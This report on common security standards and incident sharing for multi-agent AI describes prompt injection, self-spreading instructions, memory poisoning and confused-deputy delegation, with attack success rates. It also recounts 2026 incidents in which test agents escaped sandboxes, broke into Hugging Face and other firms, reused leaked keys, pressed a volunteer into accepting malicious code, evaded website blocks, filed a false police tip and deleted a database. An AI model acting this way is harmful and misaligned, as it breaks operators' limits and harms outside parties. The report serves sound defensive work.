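# Common Security Standards and Shared Incident Learning for Multi-Agent AI

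## Background: agents that work together, security standards and incident sharing

A multi-agent system consists of two or more AI agents that exchange messages, tasks, data or permissions, within one firm or between firms. Many firms build these systems from the same models, protocols and tools, so a weakness that causes harm at one firm may also exist in many others' systems. Computer security and aviation have long had a similar problem, and both rely on common standards and on channels through which competitors tell each other what went wrong. Governments, standards bodies and researchers are now trying to develop similar standards and channels for AI agents.

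### Three agents and one order

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on other computer systems. A program that finds a supplier, negotiates the price and places the order is an agent, but a chatbot that drafts an order for a clerk to send is not. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) traces the difference between agents and ordinary AI systems to the move from tasks to goals. An ordinary AI system usually finishes a task in one or a few exchanges, and an investigator can look for the fault in a single input and its output. An agent takes a long series of reasoning steps, tool calls and reads from memory, and the fault may lie in any of them.

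Agents already buy goods. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) describes agents that negotiate contracts with suppliers, and firms that are still deciding how much authority to give these agents.

Suppose a factory needs 200 air filters. The factory runs a purchasing agent, the supplier runs a sales agent, and a payment company runs a payment agent that moves money on the factory's behalf. An employee files a request with a budget of 6,000 dollars. The purchasing agent reads the request and the factory's buying rules, then asks the sales agent for an offer. The sales agent reads the stock list, the price book and the supplier's sales policy, and bargains without revealing the lowest price the supplier would take. They settle on 28 dollars a filter, or 5,600 dollars in total. The purchasing agent gets an approval number from the finance department and gives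 the payment agent the amount, the supplier's bank account and permission to pay once, and the payment agent then pays the supplier.

The buyer and seller in this example are based on a scenario in *WeClawArena* (2026), a simulated environment for testing agents that work for different users. One rule requires the purchase, sale and approval records to carry the same transaction number, item, quantity, unit price and approval number. An auditor can then confirm that everyone completed the same deal.

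The three agents form a system because each can change what the others do or know. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses this coupling to distinguish a multi-agent system from several agents that merely run side by side. The agents can all have the same design, so a supplier that runs fifty interlinked copies of one sales agent also has a multi-agent system. A contract or a platform's terms may govern links between agents in different organisations.

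The payment step is an example of delegation, in which one agent gives another a task and some authority to carry it out. Delegation can run through several agents, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that each carry a verifiable identity and sign its messages, so that the receiver can prove who sent what. Verifying an agent's identity doesn't establish whose permissions it is using. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an agent may act with an employee's access rights or under a separate identity with its own rights, and that an investigator who doesn't know which can't tell whether the agent got around the access rules or someone set them badly.

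### Vulnerabilities, near misses and incidents

Suppose a thief adds a line to a document that the sales agent reads, saying that the supplier has changed banks and all new orders must quote a new account number. This is prompt injection, text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a simpler case, in which hidden instructions in a phishing email lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. In the filter order, the sales agent passes the thief's account number to the purchasing agent, which accepts it because the message is correctly signed and comes from a known supplier. The payment agent finds a valid approval and an amount within its limit, and sends the money. The records still match on all five points because the bank account is not one of them.

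A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. Here, the vulnerability is that the payment agent will pay a new account based only on a message. If a clerk happens to notice the unfamiliar account and stops the transfer, the event is a near miss, meaning it could have become an incident but did not. If the transfer goes through, the event is an incident.

Official definitions of an AI incident differ. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies whose definitions many AI laws borrow, counts an event as an AI incident only when harm follows. Under this definition, if a thief has controlled an agent for a month but not yet taken anything, no incident has occurred. A definition for groups of agents has to be wider and include any event in which an agent causes harm, comes under an attacker's control or acts outside its authority.

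### Security and safety

Security, which protects an agent from attackers, calls for different reports than safety, which protects other people from the agent. Pustozerova and colleagues note that a conventional security report assumes an attacker, a weakness and a victim who operates the system, while reports of AI harm usually start from a model failure, such as a biased or invented answer, and may involve no attacker.

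In October 2026, three US agencies made a similar distinction by defining an "SI control incident", where "SI" is the US government's new term for AI. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and guidance, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed, and in doing so compromise the operator's limits on the task or on human oversight. The AI system is the source of the incident, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system. The agencies also defined a control near miss as an event that had a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident.

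Most cases depend on the word "uninstructed". The agencies treat an attacker's instructions as instructions, so the diverted filter payment is not primarily a control incident. If there had been no attacker and the purchasing agent had split the order in two to stay under the limit at which finance must approve, it would have been a control incident, provided the breach was significant. The agencies include unauthorised financial transactions among their examples.

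The line is usually easy to draw with a single agent. In a group, each agent trusts the output of the one before it, so an attack on the first can lead to harmful conduct by the third. In the example, the supplier has a security failure because a thief manipulated its agent. The factory sees that an agent run by a payment company it trusts, which nobody attacked directly, sent its money to a stranger. Both descriptions are right, but neither firm has enough evidence to give the other's description.

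Harm can also occur without an attacker. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), written for the government of New South Wales, warns that one agent can make a mistake that others copy or accept without question, so that their agreement looks like confirmation. The fault can also lie in how the agents interact, even when each one works as designed.

NIST may treat the two kinds of failure separately in its main guidance on incident response. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, from November 2026, the agency is considering one part for cyberattacks that involve AI and a possible second part for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. This is a reasonable way to organise a manual, but it is less useful to the person at the factory who has found 5,600 dollars missing and doesn't yet know which part applies.

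### "Super intelligence" in US documents

The "SI" in these definitions stands for "super intelligence". On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that requires federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" in their official communications, websites and reports. The order gives the new term the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in US statute (full text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*). It therefore covers a modest sales agent as well as the most advanced model. Writers on AI risk use "superintelligence" more narrowly, for a system far more capable than any human.

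MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reported that the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition. The order did not require agencies to change older documents, so the same body or project now appears under two or sometimes three names.

| Earlier name | Name since autumn 2026 | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); before June 2025, the US AI Safety Institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | The NIST centre that tests AI systems and works with industry on their security |
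| Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) | Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) | A NIST project that adapts existing security controls to AI |
| AI Security Center | Super Intelligence Security Center (SISC) | The NSA's centre for the security of AI |

CAISSI matters most for standards. Its tasks include producing guidelines for securing AI systems and helping industry develop voluntary standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The October guidance also asks firms to send voluntary reports of control incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA's centre.

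### Standards, frameworks, protocols and controls

The factory would have kept its money under a simple rule that the payment agent must not pay an account for the first time until a person at the supplier has confirmed the number by telephone. A rule like this is a control, meaning a specific technical or organisational safeguard that a standard sets out for firms to adopt. Controls are often more routine than this. For example, one that NIST added to its catalogue in 2025 specifies the electronic format in which systems record security events, according to Biometric Update's *NIST revision of SP 800-53 highlights rising stakes in patch update security*.

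A security standard is an agreed set of requirements against which an assessor can check a firm or product. The assessor asks whether the payment agent waits for the telephone call, and the answer is yes or no. A framework is a structured set of recommended practices, usually voluntary and less precise, so a firm can follow one in good faith and still have no rule about new bank accounts. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is the best-known American one, and other guidance builds on it. For example, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) applies it to incident handling.

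A protocol is the set of technical rules by which agents and tools exchange messages. It specifies, for instance, how the sales agent formats an offer and proves its identity. Two agents can follow their protocol exactly and still pass on a thief's account number. Protocols still affect security, because a flaw in one reaches everyone who uses it. And if a protocol has no place to record where a piece of data came from, the receiving agent can't check its source.

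These categories overlap in practice. NIST's Special Publication 800-53, the catalogue with the logging rule, is a long list of controls that organisations choose from. The COSIS project is meant to produce "overlays", which are selections from that list tailored to particular kinds of AI system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five overlays, including one for multi-agent systems.

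### From one firm's failure to another firm's practice

Cybersecurity standards give firms a common list of safeguards that customers, insurers and regulators can check them against. Because standards are revised only every few years, they cannot tell firms what attackers are doing now. Firms get that information from sharing bodies such as information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), through which firms in one industry exchange warnings.

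The case for doing the same with agents rests partly on their shared components and partly on the limits of testing. An agent picks its tools, data and partner agents while it runs, so, as Pustozerova and colleagues argue, the conditions behind an incident may never have existed when the developer tested the system. Some failures will therefore first appear when a firm is using the system. Existing security practice also has gaps. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* summarises a NIST workshop in May 2026 where participants said that ordinary network and device monitoring may not detect prompt injection, and that isolating one machine may not stop an agent with access to many connected services. They asked for common report formats, consistent terms and coordinated ways to share information.

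Common standards are meant to help agents from different firms work together as well as to improve security. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, which launched its programme on agents in February 2026, gave the two aims equal weight, out of concern that a fragmented market would slow adoption. The aims are compatible up to a point, but easier connections between firms also give a bad instruction more routes to spread.

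For the factory's loss to protect a stranger, a lesson has to get through seven steps:

1. Failure: the payment agent sends 5,600 dollars to the thief.
2. Record: the three firms keep their agent traces, the time-ordered records of what each agent read, produced, called and changed.
3. Report: at least one of them tells somebody outside, in terms an outsider can use.
4. Analysis: someone puts the traces together, finds the planted line and works out which other systems share the weakness.
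5. Revised control: a standards body or a software supplier turns the finding into a requirement, such as the telephone call.
6. Adoption: other firms, which have lost nothing and may never have heard of the case, put the requirement into their own systems.
7. Check: someone tests whether the new control works there, and whether the same failure has become rarer.

If any step fails, the lesson is lost. If the supplier has overwritten the document with the planted line, the factory's trace shows only a valid approval and a normal payment, and the analysts may blame the wrong agent. In their October guidance, NIST, the NSA and CISA address much of this within a single firm. They ask for tamper-resistant logs and for firms to test whether the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. Getting a second firm to run that test on its own agents is harder,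 because it must first learn of the incident and then decide that the same thing could happen to it.

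## How multi-agent systems fail, and why the same failure can appear in many firms

Attackers cause some failures in groups of agents, and ordinary mistakes or clashing goals cause others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, divides these failures into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate when people want them to compete, as sellers in a market should. The report also lists seven conditions that make these failures more likely, including private information, network effects and security weaknesses specific to groups of agents.

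This classification starts from the agents' goals. To avoid a repeat, a firm also needs to know how the failure happened: what went into the system, what passed between the agents and what came out.

### Instructions that spread

In the filter order, a planted line sent a false account number through three agents, and the damage was limited to one payment. Planted text can also include an instruction for each agent to pass the text on. The instruction enters through a message, document or software add-on, agents copy it to one another, and agents the attacker never contacted carry out the action the attacker chose.

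*AgentWorm* (2026) tested such an attack on OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running personal agents, in 2,250 trials with five models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the full attack succeeded in 63% of trials, and in 82% when the instruction arrived inside an add-on. Once an agent had saved the instruction in its startup file, the instruction survived five restarts in all 90 trials that tested this.

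In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had agents meet in pairs and exchange messages, then wiped everything except the agents' files. Agents that kept an instruction in the file they load at the start of every session passed it on in 55% of meetings, compared with 17% when the instruction was in any other file. An instruction with a transmission rate of *p* tends to spread if each carrier meets more than 1/*p* other agents, so at 55%, meeting two is enough.

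Susceptibility varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused completely, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmful content spread less well than harmless content. The same methods failed on a simulated social network, and Papadopoulos and colleagues found no evidence of very successful spread on Moltbook, a real social network for agents.

Warnings had different effects in the two experiments. In *Mind Viruses*, a short paragraph about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune, but in the *AgentWorm* trials even the most specific warning only cut the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. One likely reason is that *AgentWorm* also used links and add-ons, whereas the agents in *Mind Viruses* had to persuade each other in conversation. Isolating the agent from its host computer's settings cut the success rate of the full *AgentWorm* attack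 to zero.

These rates are specific to the models tested and will soon be out of date. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) reported that every model tested ran a malicious program when another agent asked it to. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reported that the company's latest models scored at or near the maximum on common robustness tests, but that its earlier models remained highly vulnerable to a stronger automated attacker.

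### Authority that grows through delegation

Delegation can fail even when every credential is valid. If an agent with a limited permission passes its task to another agent without the limit, the second agent can take an action that the system allows but nobody intended.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example close to the filter order. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a planted request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own permission was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and no record of that limit, so it pays. Security engineers call this a confused deputy: a program tricked into using its legitimate powers on the wrong person's behalf.

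Such an attack may leave no sign of a break-in. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that the attacker need not compromise the agent, and that the firm's permissions may formally authorise the harmful act. An investigator who looks only for unauthorised access would then miss the attack. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a subordinate agent with more powers than its task requires. An attacker who compromises that agent can do more damage than if its powers were limited to the task.

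Agents are also bad at judging whose requests to obey. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers made requests to other people's live agents. The agents complied with most of the requests and refused only those that looked openly suspicious. In response to one request, an agent disclosed 124 email records.

### False data in memory and shared files

Many agents keep notes between tasks. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, warns that an agent can act on a false note long after its source is gone. If the agent also writes documents for other people, those documents can repeat the false information.

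*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured how far false content can spread between AI assistants through shared files. In 36 simulated workflows, 3 to 12 people each had an assistant with a private memory, and the assistants were connected only by the files their users exchanged. One file contained false content, ranging from an invented preference for a soft drink to an instruction to keep running certain software. This content ended up in the memories of 38% of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna, 47% on Kimi-K2.6, 85% on GPT-OSS-120B and 98% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In larger simulations with 30 assistants and three poisoned files, it reached 60–100% of the assistants, through chains of up to eight hand-offs.

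Files prolonged the outbreak. In one run, a single document kept affecting new readers for 41 time steps and accounted for 22 of the 30 affected assistants. Clearing an assistant's memory therefore may not end the outbreak, since the assistant can pick up the falsehood again from the next file it reads. The main attack required assistants to contact the attacker's server, and strict limits on outgoing connections would block that route. The attack also took a lot of work to develop, with 4,002 development jobs for the GPT-5.6 Luna version.

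### Errors that cascade

An honest mistake or an outdated file can spread through a group of agents the same way a planted falsehood can. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. The share of factual questions it could answer correctly from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. GPT-3.5 is an old model, so current models probably lose less information.

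*From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted one error with the first agent in each of six software frameworks for building agent groups. In five of the six, every agent eventually adopted the error, even in some groups with a reviewer.

The net increase in errors in ordinary work looks smaller. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that groups of agents had about 1.1 to 1.3 times the error rate of a single agent. If a single agent fails 20 tasks in 100, a group would fail about 22 to 26. This is compatible with the earlier result, which measures how far an error spreads once it is in the system rather than how many tasks fail overall. Groups that verified their work were better at containing errors than groups of independent agents. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis of 150 agent traces that fits this finding. Most failures in those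 traces came from agents working at cross-purposes and from missing verification.

### Harmful competition and collusion

Agents that serve different people can interfere with each other even when each does roughly what its user asked. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The study used 77 scenarios in four settings and tested up to five models. In every scenario, the users shared something scarce, such as a budget or a calendar. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 when team agents could message each other.

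| Setting | One agent for everyone | One agent per user | What went wrong in teams | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | 64% of the best possible value | 30% | Many agents never acted | A lead agent told to rank jobs by value |
| Queue for software changes | 92% of the best possible value | 81% | Agents ignored relative importance | Telling agents the priority order |
| Fully booked clinic | 84% of urgent cases handled properly | 71% | Agents put patients off to a later day | Firm instructions to book the same day and act on what other callers say |
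| Group orders and bookings | Honoured a test request about twice as often as teams | | Agents committed before reading messages | Blocking checkout until the agent has read them |

Stalling was worse in larger teams. The share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% as teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while those running on Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher overall, so a firm that tracks only the total score would miss the harm to individual users. In group bookings, agents running on the two Claude models made unsupported claims about people in more than half of runs, although Paliskara and colleagues could not show that these claims caused the poor results.

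Collusion is harder to see because each agent's part may look innocent. In one test from *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), an adversary had several students' agents each ask a professor's agent about one weekday, then combined the answers. The professor's agent revealed availability and named calendar events in every run. No agent was party to all the conversations, so the combined effect of the requests would not have been visible in any single agent's trace. Papadopoulos and colleagues saw more open collusion, in which agents that had adopted a harmful ideology discussed isolating or "purging" the agents that had not.

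### Diffusion of responsibility

People in a group tend to leave a problem to someone else, which psychologists call "diffusion of responsibility." *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in AI agents. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500.

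The goals of catching 95% of sepsis cases and staying within the budget conflict. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% means treating at least 27 people. That costs 27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500 = 144,500 dollars, or 1,445 per patient. The budget allows at most 14 treatments, which would miss at least half the sepsis cases. The finished program therefore reflects how its builders weighed patients' lives against cost.

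Srinivasan and colleagues gave the task to single agents and to teams of one manager and eight coders. They ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. The teams' programs caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the other models. A firm therefore can't use a good result on one task to predict how the same model will behave in a team on another.

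In the sepsis teams, each coder tended to finish its own module. Teams tested the whole program on real data less often than single agents did, and when an agent noticed harm, it more often left the problem alone or explained it away. After adjusting for differences between models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After also adjusting for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points, so those three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. The explanation was weaker for the recommender, where it held consistently for only one model. The study covers only Anthropic's models.

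Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies. In the most reliable one, the manager named one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system. With both measures in place, teams matched single agents on the sepsis task. On the recommender task, teams came within a few points of single agents for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points short. The lead alone worked for some models, and the document alone helped modestly. A group chat helped only in part. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap on the sepsis task.

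### What makes firms fail alike

The agents at a filter factory and a hospital may run on the same model and software, even though the businesses have little in common. When one shared component or assumption causes failures in several firms, engineers call this a common-cause failure.

Models are the most obvious shared component. Hammond and colleagues argue that the cost of training keeps the number of leading models small, so many agents inherit the same weaknesses and biases. *Share-Borne AI Virus* offers some direct evidence. The attack text was fixed before the final tests, and it still spread when used with workflows and false claims it had never been adjusted for. However, each model needed its own version of the text. This suggests that two firms in different industries can share a weakness because they share a model, and that a firm with a different model has some protection.

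Protocols are also widely shared. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) cites a survey showing that such protocols let agents do more together but bring new risks in checking identities and messages. The paper also describes an attack that alters messages between agents without compromising any of the agents.

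Agent software comes with default permissions. *AgentWorm* and *Share-Borne AI Virus* both attacked OpenClaw, which by default lets agents write to memory without screening and connect to public internet addresses. Every firm that keeps those defaults has both weaknesses. Add-on tools can also have weaknesses, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that an agent's developer may not know about them.

### One hundred firms and one flaw

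Suppose 100 firms run purchasing agents, and each has a 2% chance of a serious failure in any year. The expected number of failures is 100 × 0.02 = 2 a year regardless of their causes, but the causes determine how the failures cluster.

| In one year | Independent causes | One flaw that hits every firm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of no failures | 13% | 98% |
| Chance of ten or more | about 1 in 29,000 | 2% |
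| Chance that all 100 fail | practically zero | 2% |

If firms fail independently, the chance that exactly *k* of them fail is C(100, *k*) × 0.02^*k* × 0.98^(100−*k*), where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* firms out of 100. Summing this from *k* = 10 to *k* = 100 gives 1 in 29,000. If the firms all share one flaw, either none of them fail or all 100 do.

The shared flaw is also harder to notice. The industry has an 82% chance of going ten years without a failure (0.98^10), and could easily take this for proof that its agents are safe. If the causes were independent, even one year without a failure would be unusual.

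Real firms fall somewhere between these extremes, but even a small shared risk can make a mass failure much more likely. If a tenth of each firm's risk came from a common flaw and the rest from its own causes, the chance of ten or more failures would be about 0.2%, nearly 60 times what it would be if all the causes were independent.

The value of an incident report also depends on how far apart the failures occur. If the flaw affects the 100 firms one after another over several months, the first firm's report could protect the other 99, but if it affects them all within an hour, the report comes too late.

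### Failures that depend on a firm's own set-up

The same weakness can do more harm at one firm than at another. The Frontier Model Forum observes that a prompt injection may do little to an agent in a tight sandbox (a confined environment with few permissions), but could leak data or change systems if the agent has broad access to files and stored passwords. A firm that reads another firm's report therefore has to check its own agents' permissions before it knows whether the case applies. A protocol's security also varies between firms, because it depends partly on how carefully each one implements it.

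Failures of coordination are more local still. The clinic's instructions about same-day appointments are no use to a purchasing department. Even the idea of a lead agent did not carry over between settings in *Worse Together*. A lead helped teams that shared a computing budget, but when Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group bookings with a lead in charge of checkout, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 47.4% of cases, compared with 45.5% with no change. Other firms may find the test more useful than the remedy, because they can run the same task with one agent and with a team and compare the results.

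Who can fix a failure also depends on where its cause lies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes systems that one organisation governs alone, systems that several organisations run under agreed rules, and open environments where nobody is in charge. The filter order falls in the second group. The factory can require a telephone call before any payment to a new account, but only the supplier can stop its sales agent from obeying text that a stranger has planted in a document.

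## The agent incidents of 2026 and what recurred in them

The case for sharing incidents depends on whether one firm's failures tend to recur at others. According to a commentary in SC Media, companies that keep incidents to themselves will each discover the same problems alone. Many of the incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 are dated, which makes it possible to check whether this happens. Most of the disclosed incidents occurred while companies were testing models, and most involved a single agent acting alone, so they are better evidence about repeated failures than about groups of agents.

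### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents cybersecurity tasks in a sandbox with no direct connection to the internet. Instead of solving the tasks, some agents looked for the answers and inferred that Hugging Face might have them.

According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents working on separate tasks used a shared internal software service as a message board to exchange requests, tools and passwords. OpenAI had not intended them to communicate. Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests* reports that more than 1,000 agents took part. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

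The intrusion is usually summarized as 17,600 actions over 4.5 days. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, added up the daily totals and got 17,613. The 4.5 days cover the whole campaign, which began on 9 July. Hugging Face later clarified that the agents were active inside its systems for about two and a half days, from 11 to 13 July.

Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the two companies compared their findings on 20 July. The agents' files included passwords and keys that Hugging Face had already replaced after the break-in. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

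OpenAI had seen earlier signs. Around 26 May, 46 days before the agents entered Hugging Face, an internal team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June an alert led responders to the same kind of activity, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the shared service had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, fixed the flaws they knew about and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. Both the sandbox and the process for deciding how to act on alerts had failed. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

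The agents' behaviour also had a traceable cause. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved. Training had made matters worse. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that agents in one training run increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when the tools they were supposed to use didn't work.

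Much of this account relies on OpenAI's own statements. OpenAI let researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate only the week of the attack, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The missed signals in May and June fall outside that week.

### One evaluator and several laboratories

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day Anthropic had found six runs in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems at a total of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. On 27 July Anthropic notified Irregular, the outside company that had run the tests with it, and the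 affected organisations, though at first it could reach only two of the three. Neither of those two had noticed anything. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July.

The failed control was the barrier between the test and the internet. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In one case, the name of the fictional company Claude was supposed to attack matched a real company's web address. In another, Claude published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

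Anthropic found that a single copy of Claude acted in each of these incidents and never tried to coordinate with other agents, so none was a multi-agent incident. SecurityWeek describes a fourth case, also with one model, in which Claude gained administrator access to an outside system and read someone's personal information. The session ended only when the model had used up its computing budget.

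Google's cases were very similar. In May, during tests run by Irregular, Gemini models got onto the internet and broke into three real companies that had the same names as fictional ones. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Irregular blamed the same security issues that caused other laboratories' incidents, and that Irregular told all the relevant laboratories in late July. Google confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported them. According to Financial Express, Google had not disclosed them earlier because it considered that its safety measures had worked, since Gemini stopped once it recognised that the companies were real. Neither account describes any cooperation between agents. Sabin also lists Meta among the companies whose models caused breaches in Irregular's tests, and The Indian Express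 describes Meta's disclosure as smaller in scale than OpenAI's.

These incidents fit the definition of a common-cause failure, with a contractor as the shared component. Claude and Gemini come from different companies, and a firm that compared only its models, protocols and software with its competitors' would have found little reason to worry. A source told Axios that the laboratories and Irregular had not fully agreed on how each test should handle internet access, so part of the fault lay in their incomplete agreement. The remedy, which is easy to copy, is to check from inside the test machine before each test whether it can reach the internet.

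### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent invented several online identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI told GitHub, which hosted the project, before publishing its account. Reuters' *New report raises concerns over safeguards for advanced AI agents* (2026) gives the publication date as 4 August.

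AISI had deliberately allowed internet access to see what the models could do at full strength, so no agent escaped from a sandbox in this incident. The exercise had no dedicated real-time monitoring, and general security monitoring caught the problem three days after it began.

This incident was partly multi-agent. One agent carried out most of the activity, but it left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. Something similar had happened at OpenAI on 19 July, when agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the shared service and used it to regain administrator access. In both cases, an agent that had finished its run could still help the next one, much as a single poisoned document kept affecting new readers in *Share-Borne AI Virus*. Responders who stop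 an agent therefore also have to find what it left behind.

### Failures outside cybersecurity tests

Some incidents happened during tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. On 18 June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when an Australian government website blocked its access to some data. The agent got around the restrictions on another site, a portal for statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and read files that were not public. It acted alone, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Investigators have found no sign that it reached patient records. OpenAI did not discover the breach until 11 August, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), and emailed the agency on 10 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reported that the email went to a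 public mailbox that staff checked once a day. The prime minister announced the breach on 24 September.

On 18 July an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. The incident again involved a single model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts and buying things, but not submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached a detective. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

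PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. Its founder reported that in late April 2026 a coding agent, in ordinary business use, deleted the company's live database and backups within seconds. The agent had found an access key that allowed far more than its task required, and nothing forced it to ask a person before deleting data. This incident also involved a single agent. Unlike the companies testing models, PocketOS could hardly have missed the loss, and its founder described it in public within days.

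### Could one case have warned the next firm?

| Event | Happened | Operator noticed | Those affected told | Control that failed | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests, three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | From 27 July | Block on internet access | One in each run |
| PocketOS | Late April | Within days | Within days | Limits on a key; approval before deletion | One |
| Google's tests, three companies | May | By late July | By 18 September | Block on internet access | No cooperation reported |
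| Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | Live monitoring; limits on the agent | One |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | Sandbox; response to alerts | Many |
| Philadelphia police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | Instructions about web forms | One |
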